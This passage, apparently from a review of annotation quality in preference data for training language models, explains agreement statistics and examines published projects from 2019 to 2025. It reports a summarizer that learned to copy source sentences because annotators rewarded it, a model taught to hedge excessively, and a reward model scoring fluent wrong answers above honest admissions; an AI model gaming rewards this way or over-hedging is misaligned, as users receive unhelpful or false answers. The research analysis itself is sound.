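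The acceptance rate also depends on the reviewer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested for tables of emissions data. Those with a lower opinion of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers who go through one annotator's work at a time quickly form an opinion of that annotator. The evidence for such first impressions is mixed. In *Bias in the Loop*, the accuracy of the first three suggestions did not affect how people treated the next seven. But ten tables may be too few to build trust, and people may judge a colleague differently from a program.

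A rising acceptance rate is hard to interpret for the same reason, since the labels may have improved or the reviewer may have become more trusting. A supervisor can find out which by adding labels she knows are wrong to the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Acceptance rates from earlier jobs are even less useful. Crowdsourcing platforms let employers filter workers by these rates, but Klie and colleagues cite an analysis that found no clear relation between them and the quality of the work.

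### Adjudication

When a project sends conflicting labels to a supervisor for adjudication, it can count how often she agrees with each annotator. This method focuses her effort on the items where at least one annotator must be wrong.

It also leaves out every item on which the annotators agree. If two annotators each label 83% of items correctly and make their mistakes independently, about 28% of items go to the adjudicator, while on another 3% both annotators give the same wrong label and nobody checks it. The three annotators who always prefer the longer answer never disagree, so the adjudicator sees none of their items, even though 40% of their labels are wrong. She would find such errors if she also reviewed a random sample of undisputed items.

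An adjudicator who sees the competing labels can be anchored by them, particularly if she knows who gave each one. Many projects have no such adjudicator. Klie and colleagues found that most projects settled conflicts by majority vote, which adds no information about what the supervisor wanted.

### The direction of the errors

A match rate shows how often an annotator errs, but not on which labels. To see that, the supervisor needs a confusion matrix, a table that shows, for each label the supervisor gave, how often the annotator gave that label and each of the others. The table below compares two annotators on the same 100 pairs of answers. One always picks the longer answer, and the other errs at random on 40% of pairs.

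| Supervisor prefers | First annotator picks longer | First annotator picks shorter | Second annotator picks longer | Second annotator picks shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer (60 pairs) | 60 | 0 | 36 | 24 |
| Shorter answer (40 pairs) | 40 | 0 | 16 | 24 |

Both annotators match the supervisor on 60 pairs. The first annotator's errors all fall in the bottom row, which indicates systematic divergence. The second annotator's errors are spread over both rows in proportion to the number of pairs in each, as expected if they were random.

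Adding annotators helps only with random errors. The majority vote of 25 independent annotators like the second would match the supervisor on about 85% of pairs, but the majority vote of 25 who share the first annotator's rule would still match her on only 60%.

A confusion matrix shows that an annotator is following a rule only if its categories reflect that rule. Projects usually store preference labels as "Answer 1" and "Answer 2", and shuffle the order. If the supervisor prefers each position 50 times, the annotator who always picks the longer answer will match her on about 30 of the 50 pairs in each row, and the errors will look random. To find the rule, the supervisor has to sort the same labels by length, formatting, position and whatever else she suspects, and she can still miss a rule she hasn't thought of.

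### From agreement to accuracy

Under one strong assumption, the agreement between annotators does imply how often they are right. Suppose two judges choose between two answers, each is right with probability p, and neither's mistakes make the other's more likely. They are both right with probability p × p, and both wrong with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). With only two answers, judges who are both wrong have picked the same one, so they agree in either case:

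agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If the judges agree on 72% of pairs, p is about either 0.83 or 0.17. The agreement rate alone doesn't determine which, because judges who are usually wrong agree just as often as judges who are usually right.

A majority of three such judges is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.83 this comes to about 92%. The majority matches a fourth judge less often than that, because the fourth judge also makes mistakes. They match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17, or about 78%.

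Stiennon and colleagues' project provides a rough check. Its annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and a single annotator agreed with researchers at the same rate. Taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with researchers to 77%, close to the predicted 78%. If the annotators' errors had all come from a shared rule, the majority would have matched the researchers no better than a single annotator did, so the gain suggests that much of the error was independent.

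The independence assumption often fails, and differences in difficulty between pairs are enough to violate it. Suppose everyone judges 44% of pairs correctly and guesses at random on the other 56%. Two judges again agree 72% of the time, since 44% plus half of 56% is 72%. But now each judge is right on only 72% of pairs, and so is a majority of three, because taking the majority of random guesses is no more accurate than a single guess. The same agreement rate is therefore compatible with a majority label that is right 92% or 72% of the time.

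*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) reports a related problem from a project in which annotators marked names in text. All the annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. Shared misreadings of the guidelines, discussion between annotators and suggestions that they all see have the same effect. In each case the formula overstates accuracy. For the three annotators who always prefer the longer answer, it gives 100% instead of 60%.

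### Agreement between supervisors

Supervisors make mistakes and disagree with one another too, which limits how well any annotator can match them. If an annotator is right with probability p and a supervisor with probability q, and their errors are independent, they match with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose two supervisors label the same pairs separately and agree on 73%. By the formula above, each is right about 84% of the time. An annotator who never made a mistake would match either supervisor on only 84% of pairs, and one as accurate as the supervisors would match on 73%. If annotators were required to reach 90% agreement with a supervisor, neither supervisor would meet that requirement when checked against the other's labels.

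Projects that report only how often annotators agree with their supervisors leave out the figure needed to interpret it, which is how often supervisors agree with each other. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of one set of comparisons. That looks poor on its own, but researchers agreed with each other on only 73%. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that the annotators were better judges than the researchers.

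The comparison is fair only if the supervisors work alone and from the same guidelines, as the annotators do. Otherwise the supervisors' agreement sets a standard that nobody working alone could meet.

Supervisors can also disagree with each other systematically. If one prefers short summaries and the other wants every detail, no annotator can satisfy both, and the average match rate will make a good annotator look careless. A confusion matrix of one supervisor's labels against the other's would show this. The supervisors can fix the problem by agreeing on what they want and rewriting the guidelines, since retraining annotators cannot resolve the supervisors' disagreement.

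### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced a similar difficulty with patient records, where several clinicians could record different answers and nobody had the true one. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, use a recent version of their method, which starts from majority labels. In outline, the procedure is:

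1. Take the majority label of each item as a first guess at the true label.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the current guesses, and fill in a confusion matrix for that annotator. Count how common each label is.
3. Use the matrices to calculate, for each item, the probability of every possible true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

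Researchers can estimate annotators' error rates from how often the annotators agree with each other, even when the dataset doesn't include the correct answers. Suppose annotators A and B agree on 82% of two-way choices, and each agrees with C on 74%. If their errors are independent and they are right more often than not, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A and B and 80% for C.

Step 3 multiplies how common a label is by the probability that each annotator would respond as she did if that label were true. The following table restates a worked example from Passonneau and Carpenter in terms of safety labels, with one answer in five being unsafe.

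| Annotator | Calls an unsafe answer unsafe | Calls a safe answer unsafe | Label for this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Unsafe |
| B | 65% | 30% | Unsafe |
| C | 90% | 20% | Safe |

If the answer is unsafe, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. If it is safe, the product is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives an 11% probability that the answer is unsafe, although two of the three annotators labelled it unsafe. A and B raise too many false alarms for their votes to outweigh C's, and the probability is lower still because most answers are safe.

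The method can also use a biased annotator's labels. If someone labels too many answers unsafe, the method records this in her matrix and gives her "safe" labels more weight. An annotator who calls 90% of answers unsafe regardless of whether they are has no effect on the result. But Klie and colleagues found only three datasets whose creators reported combining labels with a probabilistic method of this kind.

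All of this depends on the annotators having different biases. Suppose the three annotators who always prefer the longer answer work with a fourth, who always gives the supervisor's label. In step 1, the majority label is the longer answer for every pair. In step 2, the three annotators match the majority labels every time, while the fourth matches only 60% of them. Step 3 then gives the longer answer a probability of 100% on every pair, and repeating the steps changes nothing. The method therefore rates the three annotators as perfect and the fourth as poor, even though only the fourth understood the task.

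More data would not correct this. The calculation uses only the annotators' labels, so it treats whatever best explains their agreement as the true label. When they share a convention, that convention is the best explanation. Passonneau and Carpenter similarly note that if too many annotators deliberately give wrong answers, the model cannot distinguish correct answers from false ones. Bonagiri and colleagues show that their version ranks AI systems consistently when some annotators drop out, provided the model's assumptions hold and there are enough items. But a ranking based on a shared preference for length would be just as consistent.

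Gold items can reveal the problem, because they show that each of the three annotators matches the supervisor only 60% of the time, but they don't fully correct the estimates. Even with those error rates, the method treats three identical votes as independent evidence. If the supervisor prefers each position equally often, the method calculates a 77% probability that the three are right, when the true figure is 60%.

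### Labeling the same item twice

A confusion matrix shows that an annotator departs from the supervisor, but a single set of labels cannot show whether she would do so again on the same items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing noise such as fatigue or distraction. In one illustration, an annotator without medical knowledge twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, but accepts a true claim about Venus once and rejects it once. Only the repeated labels make it possible to tell that the first error comes from a gap in knowledge and the second from a lapse.

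Test-retest agreement, the share of items an annotator labels the same way twice, helps distinguish random errors from settled disagreement with the supervisor. Suppose an annotator matches the supervisor on 70% of two-way choices. If all her errors are random, equally likely on every item and independent between attempts, she will agree with herself on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of items. If she instead agrees with herself on 90%, most of her departures from the supervisor are settled views, and removing the random errors would raise her match only to about 72%. She needs clearer instructions or a conversation with the supervisor, whereas the inconsistent annotator may need shorter shifts.

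The result also depends on how much time passes before annotators see an item again. After a few minutes they may remember their answer, and after a year their views may have changed.

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie and colleagues, 2025) found only 56 papers with a test-retest check, as mentioned earlier. More than half were about machine translation. Fifteen did not give enough information to work out the delay between test and retest, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. The two papers that compared different delays both found that consistency fell as the delay grew. Abercrombie and colleagues chose a delay of two weeks for their own experiment.

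They also proposed interpreting agreement between annotators together with each annotator's consistency with themselves. If annotators disagree with each other but are self-consistent, they probably hold different opinions. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the items may be ambiguous or the work careless. Their experiment did not support this idea, plausible as it is. Experts' judgements of which items were subjective or ambiguous were not clearly related to the two measures.

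Annotators can also gradually change their standards as a group. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches and tracked how often annotators preferred one source, which stayed roughly constant. This check doesn't require anyone to label an item twice, but it would miss changes that cancel out across annotators.

Supervisors can also take the test, which is particularly useful when a project has only one supervisor. If she agrees with her own earlier labels on 80% of two-way choices, and her inconsistency is temporary random error, then an annotator who knew her settled opinion on every item would match her labels only about 89% of the time.

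## Agreement rates recorded in language-model training projects

Developers who train language models on preference comparisons often report how often their annotators agreed. Most published rates lie between 60% and 80%, but they come from different tasks, so comparing rates between projects can mislead. Comparing rates within a project is safer, in particular checking whether annotators agree with the researchers as often as the researchers agree with each other.

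### A summarizer that learned to copy

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI project that trained GPT-2, a small language model by later standards, on people's choices between its outputs. The tasks included continuing a passage from a book in a positive and happy way and summarizing Reddit posts and news articles. Annotators saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The company Scale AI recruited and managed them, and the researchers conveyed what they wanted through brief written instructions and about 100 examples they had labeled themselves.

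To check the labels, two researchers labeled a sample of 100 items that five annotators had already labeled. The researchers chose the same output as each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They agreed with the annotators less often, but the paper gives two sets of figures. According to the main text, researchers and annotators agreed on 38% of happy continuations and 46% of Reddit summaries. A table in the appendix lists these figures as agreement between annotators, and gives agreement between researchers and annotators as 44% and 38%, respectively. The table is probably right, since it includes margins of error and describes the sample.

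The two tasks may have gone wrong in different ways. On happy continuations, annotators matched a researcher (44%) more often than they matched each other (38%), which would happen if they were aiming at the researchers' standard but often missing it. On Reddit summaries, they matched each other (46%) more often than they matched a researcher (38%), which suggests that they shared a standard of their own. The researcher figures have a margin of ±5 percentage points, so the rates alone are weak evidence for these explanations.

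After training on 60,000 labels, the summarizer copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Three annotators then voted on each of 1,024 Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles, comparing the model's summary with one written by a person. They preferred the model's summary for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They also preferred the text's first three sentences to the human summary for 97% of the Reddit posts and 89% of the news articles, and preferred those three sentences to the model's summary slightly more than half the time.

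Annotators strongly preferred the model's summaries to those written by people, but Ziegler and colleagues concluded that there was "a mismatch between the notion of quality we wanted" and what annotators had evaluated. One explanation they considered was that the instructions told annotators to penalize information that was not in the text, but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. The instructions could explain why the model copied, but not why annotators preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suggested that speed could explain this preference, because checking whether a sentence appears in the text is easy, so annotators who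 mostly check for copying can get through more items.

Quality control did not catch the problem. Scale AI had a few trusted annotators label many items, kept the items on which several of them agreed, and used those to test everyone else. Freelancers who did badly lost the work. This test measured agreement among annotators, and Scale AI only sometimes checked labels against a small number of the researchers' own. If the trusted annotators liked copied sentences, the test would have favoured freelancers who liked them too. Ziegler and colleagues do not report whether this happened. They blame the pace of the project. New labels went into training almost as soon as they arrived, so some of a poor annotator's labels had often been used before anyone noticed.

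### Closer supervision

Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries the following year and tried to fix the mismatch. They first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few annotators, then wrote instructions for a larger group. New annotators did paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some items they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or agreed with the researchers too rarely did not continue.

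The labeling task also changed. Annotators first read each summary without the post and wrote down their interpretation, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed if they had already read the post. They then read the post, chose between two summaries and recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's items came from a shared pool, so the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the annotators. Annotators could also ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a researcher on a video call. The researchers kept the good annotators for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

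This contact was necessary partly because the instructions could not settle every case. They listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, starting with whether it captured the essence of the post, but gave no fixed rule for trading one against another. Annotators were supposed to learn how to do this through practice and feedback. The researchers picked out one pair of summaries as especially hard to compare. In the original post, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, and that her bridal party was hard to organize. One summary covered both worries but wrongly said she doubted whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the first and three chose the second.

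The work took thousands of hours of annotators' time and a lot of researchers' time. By the end, annotators agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

### The two projects on one scale

The raw rates from the two projects are not comparable because annotators chose among four outputs in 2019 and between two in 2020. The table therefore also gives each rate corrected for chance agreement, which is 25% with four outputs and 50% with two. The 2019 figures come from the appendix, and the 2020 figures come from comparisons between summaries written by the same small model.

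| Reddit summaries | 2019: raw | 2019: corrected | 2020: raw | 2020: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Annotators with researchers | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Annotators with each other | 46% | 0.28 | 69% | 0.37 |

The 2019 paper's main text gives 46% as the rate at which annotators agreed with researchers. If that rate is correct, their agreement after correcting for chance is 0.28 instead of 0.17, still far below the 0.48 among researchers.

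The correction does not make the two formats fully equivalent. Suppose two people judge four summaries, two good and two bad, and can tell good from bad but can only guess between two good ones or two bad ones. If each person picks the best of the four, they match half the time, and the corrected figure is 0.33. If they instead judge all six possible pairs, as in the 2020 format, they agree on the four pairs that contain a good and a bad summary and half the time on the other two. Their agreement is then 83%, or 0.67 after correction, which is twice the figure for picking the best of four.

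Researchers used the same format as their annotators in each project, so their agreement with each other helps in comparing the two projects. It barely changed, from 0.48 in 2019 to 0.46 in 2020. Annotators matched researchers far less often than researchers matched each other in 2019, but not in 2020. Annotators had also matched each other more often than they matched researchers in 2019. This reversed in 2020, so there is no longer any sign of a separate standard that only the annotators shared.

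The figures do not show which change closed the gap. Between the two projects, the researchers changed the annotators' instructions, training and recruitment, the number of options, and the models that wrote the summaries. They also sent out large batches of items instead of continuously feeding labels into model training, and selected annotators who agreed with them. Selection alone could raise the agreement rate even if no annotator improved, and its effect cannot be separated from that of feedback using the information in the papers.

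Annotators' responses to copied text also suggest that their standard had changed. The 2019 annotators almost always preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human summary, but the 2020 annotators gave simple copying low scores. The human summaries were also better in 2020, because Stiennon and colleagues left out the shortest ones, which were usually bad.

For news articles, the 2020 annotators still preferred the first three sentences, giving them an average of 6.23 out of 7 against 5.54 for the human summaries. Much of the gap came from length, and adjusting for it reduced the copied sentences' score to 5.68. The researchers examined 143 cases and found 20 in which an annotator had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the human summary. In 13 of those 20, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in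 the article. The human summaries were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers generally agreed with the annotators. Some of the 84% preference for the copying model in 2019 may therefore have reflected poor human summaries rather than poor judgement by the annotators.

### Harder pairs and discussed pairs

Agreement in the 2020 project also depended on which summaries were being compared. The hardest pairs were two summaries by the same trained model, and the easiest were a model's summary and a human one. Annotators and researchers agreed on about 65% of comparisons when the pairs were hardest and the annotators least proficient, and on about 85% when the pairs were easiest and the annotators most proficient. Researchers working separately agreed with each other on about 65% to 80% of comparisons.

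Agreement tends to fall as a model improves. When both summaries in a pair came from a model trained only to imitate human summaries, annotators agreed with each other on 69% to 71% of pairs. When both came from the larger model after training on preferences, they agreed on 60%, plus or minus six points. A supervisor who saw only the falling rate might think the annotators were getting careless. She could check by having them label the same set of pairs from time to time.

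Researchers agreed about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed with each other, which suggests that few of their disagreements came from fixed differences in taste. One researcher may have pointed out a mistake in a summary that the other had missed, or one may simply have given way. Only the first would make the discussed labels more accurate, but the agreement rate is the same either way.

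### Removing the doubtful labels

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether removing doubtful labels improved the reward model, using annotators' confidence in each choice and how often each annotator agreed with the researchers. Removing them generally made the model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still worth including, and leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

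Random error would explain this result, since a model can learn well from noisy labels if there are enough of them. In this project, doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Throwing away half the labels would therefore lower accuracy by about a point, unless the remaining labels were cleaner by enough to make up for it.

The project's agreement rates fit this explanation, since they also suggest that much of the error was independent. The larger reward model, trained on the annotators' labels, agreed with researchers on 78% of comparisons but with individual annotators on only 71%. Choices pooled from at least three annotators matched the researchers' choices 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a single annotator on the same kind of comparison. In both cases, combining many people's labels brought the result closer to what the researchers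 wanted.

The filtering result has two limits. The weakest annotators had already left, so the test compared good annotators with slightly less good ones. The project also usually measured a reward model's accuracy by how well it predicted labels from the same group of annotators, so removing those who disagreed with the researchers could move a reward model towards the researchers' view without raising its measured accuracy.

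### Two chat assistants from 2022

When developers began training general assistants, annotators had to judge a wider range of text than summaries, from short stories to advice. Two projects published in 2022 supervised their annotators in very different ways.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers that the researchers had also labeled. The researchers aimed to hire people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time on both tasks, but did not apply the cutoff strictly. They also graded candidates' answers to sensitive prompts. Once hired, the contractors received detailed instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

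The screened annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, or 0.45 after correcting for chance. A second group, recruited through the same companies but without the screening test, agreed on 77.3%, or 0.55. The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. Ouyang and colleagues do not give a reason for it. The second group may have had easier pairs to judge, or the screening may have selected people who were sensitive to harmful content but disagreed about it. Screening for agreement with researchers did not produce a group that agreed especially well among themselves. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how often the hired annotators matched the researchers during the labeling work.

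Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their reward models had learned only the habits of particular annotators. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained the models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they had trained on. Most of what the models had learned was therefore common to all the annotators, but the test could not distinguish sound judgement from a shared bias.

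The project also had problems that no agreement rate would reveal. The researchers told annotators to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because they cared most about those two. An annotator who followed the training instructions perfectly was therefore applying a different standard from the researchers' final one. The researchers also asked annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspect that this taught the model to hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Annotators who rewarded hedging would have agreed with each other and with their instructions.

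Anthropic did much less to define the task. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes letting annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmful" largely as they saw fit, in the hope that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. Most of the annotators came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data at that stage. The researchers decided whom to keep mainly by how well and how variedly the annotators wrote in their conversations with the model, and did not select for agreement.

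The researchers later labeled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time, or 0.26 after correction for chance. They called this poor compared with the OpenAI projects. The sampling error is about five points either way, and they suspected the sample was unlucky because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. However, the dataset already excluded comparisons in which the annotator had only the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement.

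The annotators had hardly any guidelines, so it would be unfair to call the other 37% mistakes. Despite the low agreement rate, the largest version of the reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, as in the summary project. It also scored 86% on a separate set of comparisons that the researchers had written to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

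The reward model's three most confident mistakes on that test, however, were all failures of honesty. In the worst one, it scored a fluent explanation of American presidential elections that contained several wrong numbers above an admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues had told annotators that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and noticed that annotators often preferred answers with broken web links. Rewarding convincing answers without checking them is systematic divergence, and the reward model may have learned it. This link is only plausible, because researchers wrote the test's misleading answers by hand, while the reward model had trained only on text written by models.

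### Models as annotators

Many developers now use language models to make preference comparisons. They often defend the practice with agreement rates, usually arguing that a model can replace human annotators if it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other.

This test is easiest to pass when people hardly agree with each other. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) compared GPT-4 with people who judged which of two texts would better achieve a stated outcome. On 200 pairs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.170 among the people and 0.219 between the people and GPT-4, and the paper concludes that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute. But with two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.170 means people agreed on fewer than 59% of pairs. GPT-4 also agreed slightly less with the annotators' majority label (0.192) than with individual annotators. If the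 annotators had been making random errors around a standard that GPT-4 shared, GPT-4 should have agreed more with the majority, as the researchers did in the summary project. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to trust either set of labels.

*HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, also found that models agreed with human annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other, but at a higher rate. Its developers collected four labels per pair from graduates who were native English speakers with very high approval ratings on a crowdsourcing platform. Each person's agreement with the others averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. Several ways of using GPT-4 models as the annotator scored between 62.6% and 67.4%. A model that scores 67% agrees with the group about as often as another member does.

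Agreement is much higher when annotators can look up the answer than in preference tasks. For *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), master's students in science and engineering used reference answers to mark a model's solutions to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. Their labels matched those of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 91% to 95% of solutions, depending on the set of problems. The paper still advises caution about using GPT-4o mini's labels for evaluation. The higher agreement suggests that low agreement in preference tasks comes partly from the question and not only from the annotators.

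Models can also agree with each other more than 90% of the time on preferences, where no reference answer exists. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a large Chinese preference dataset labeled by models and had three doctoral students and six models, including GPT-4, check 300 comparisons. This table shows their results, averaged over all pairs of annotators of each kind.

| Annotators compared | Average agreement | Range |
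|---|---|---|
| Two people | 78% | 77–80% |
| A person and a model | 83% | 74–90% |
| Two models | 93% | 90–96% |

Jin and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. The middle row gives this claim some support, since the average person agreed with the models slightly more than with the other people. The 93% figure adds much less support than it seems to.

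Part of the difference comes from the procedure. Each model scored both answers on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then scored them again in the opposite order, and the answer with the higher average won, whereas each person made a single choice. Averaging several scores reduces random error, so people would probably agree more if they did the same. People could also declare a tie, which gave them an extra way to disagree.

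The models may also make the same mistakes. Developers train language models on much of the same text, and sometimes on each other's outputs, so two models can share a bias toward a certain style when two strangers might not. The previous section's formula for converting agreement into accuracy allows a rough check. If the three people made independent errors, each was right about 88% of the time by their shared standard. To match them 83% of the time, a model would have to be right about 94% of the time by that standard. Two such models with independent errors would agree on 88% of comparisons, but these models agreed on 93%. Shared errors could explain the extra five points, but with only 300 comparisons and three people, the gap could still be due to chance.

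The six models agreed with one student on 83% to 90% of comparisons, but with another on only 74% to 80%. If the supervisor wanted the second student's judgement, the models would be reproducing the wrong person's preferences. The check cannot show whether this happened, because it included no labels from a supervisor.

Shared preferences can also distort tests of the finished model. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4's labels to build their preference dataset, then used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both successors of models used in the agreement check, to grade the models trained on it. The trained models generally scored higher than models trained on other public datasets, but if the graders share the annotators' preferences, some of that gain may come from matching them.

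## What disagreements turn out to be when labels are examined again

An agreement rate shows how many labels conflict, but not why. One inexpensive way to look for reasons is to reread the disputed items in existing labeled data and check which explanations fit. Researchers have done this with material ranging from chatbot answers to Sumerian myths.

### Disputed pairs of answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two preference datasets for which they had every annotator's label, not just the combined one. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, the NVIDIA dataset described earlier, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues counted the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They also restored the pairs with the most disagreement, which the published version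 of HelpSteer2 leaves out, for a total of about 12,000 pairs.

A pair of answers counts as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator's preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who clearly preferred it. Agreement, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

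Counting diverging pairs cannot distinguish differences in taste from careless mistakes, because one dissenter out of four is enough to make a pair diverge. If four annotators each accidentally picked the wrong answer on 12% of pairs, they would split on about 40% of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
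|---|---|---|
| Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format: lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt: the answers address different valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity: how much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
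| Safety: one answer objects to the request | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities: one answer says the task is impossible | 4% | 4% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair could have several causes. In one MultiPref pair, coded under verbosity, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was a 356-word numbered list of factors such as style. The other was a 53-word reply that it depends on the person's preference.

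Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotation errors, but their coding supports this less firmly than it may seem to. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the chatbot's answers, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently. None of the ten causes is annotator carelessness or confusion, so the coding could not have shown carelessness even if it was common.

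Almost any two answers differ in length or layout, so it is easy to find a plausible reason for a disagreement. Zhang and colleagues coded only the pairs on which annotators disagreed. If 40% of the pairs on which annotators agreed also differed greatly in length, length would not explain the disagreements.

To test the categories, three of the researchers coded the same 50 new pairs from each dataset. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref, just above Krippendorff's lower boundary of 0.667, and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, just below it. People who had not devised the categories might have agreed less. The percentages are also imprecise. Even with a sample of 150 pairs, the 24% figure for errors would have a margin of about seven points either way.

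If the supervisor had no view on length, the annotators were free to differ over the necklace answers, and their split was a matter of taste. If she wanted short answers and never said so, those who chose the 356-word answer departed from her judgement because the guidelines had a gap. The answers and labels look the same in both cases. Either way, the split matters for training because reward models tend to score disputed pairs almost as decisively as undisputed ones, as a later section describes.

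### More labels for the same item

If each item has one right answer and annotators differ only through random error, the distribution of labels should show a single peak as more are collected. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, looked for that peak in judgements about whether one sentence follows from another.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 500 pairs of sentences from five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 people on Mechanical Turk. Raters assumed that the first sentence was true and moved a slider to show how likely the second was. For example, if a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water, she is almost certainly outside, so the slider should go far to the right. Nothing indicates whether her hair is brown, so for that sentence the slider should stay in the middle. After removing raters whose answers barely correlated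 with the others' or who had labeled too little, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 labels each.

For each pair, they set aside ten labels and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which could be wide if the pair was hard. The other could combine several bell curves if that seemed to fit the labels better. They then checked which model better predicted the ten labels set aside. If the extra peaks had only reflected chance clusters, the second model would have predicted those labels worse than the first.

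A single peak was enough for most pairs. Where the labels needed extra peaks, those peaks usually improved the prediction and very rarely harmed it. Averaging the labels of a pair with two peaks can give a value that hardly anyone chose. Disagreement also persisted when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski varied how much context raters saw.

This is good evidence against random scatter around one right answer, at least for a minority of pairs, but it does not establish that people hold two stable opinions. Two peaks could come from two groups of people, or from individuals who are undecided between two readings and might choose the other if asked again. Each person rated a pair only once, so the data fit both explanations.

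Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept the instructions brief because they wanted the inferences people naturally make rather than conformity to a definition. A supervisor with a stricter idea of inference might find that some of the peaks in the ratings merge once she explains how much background knowledge to use.

### Separating the item from the annotator

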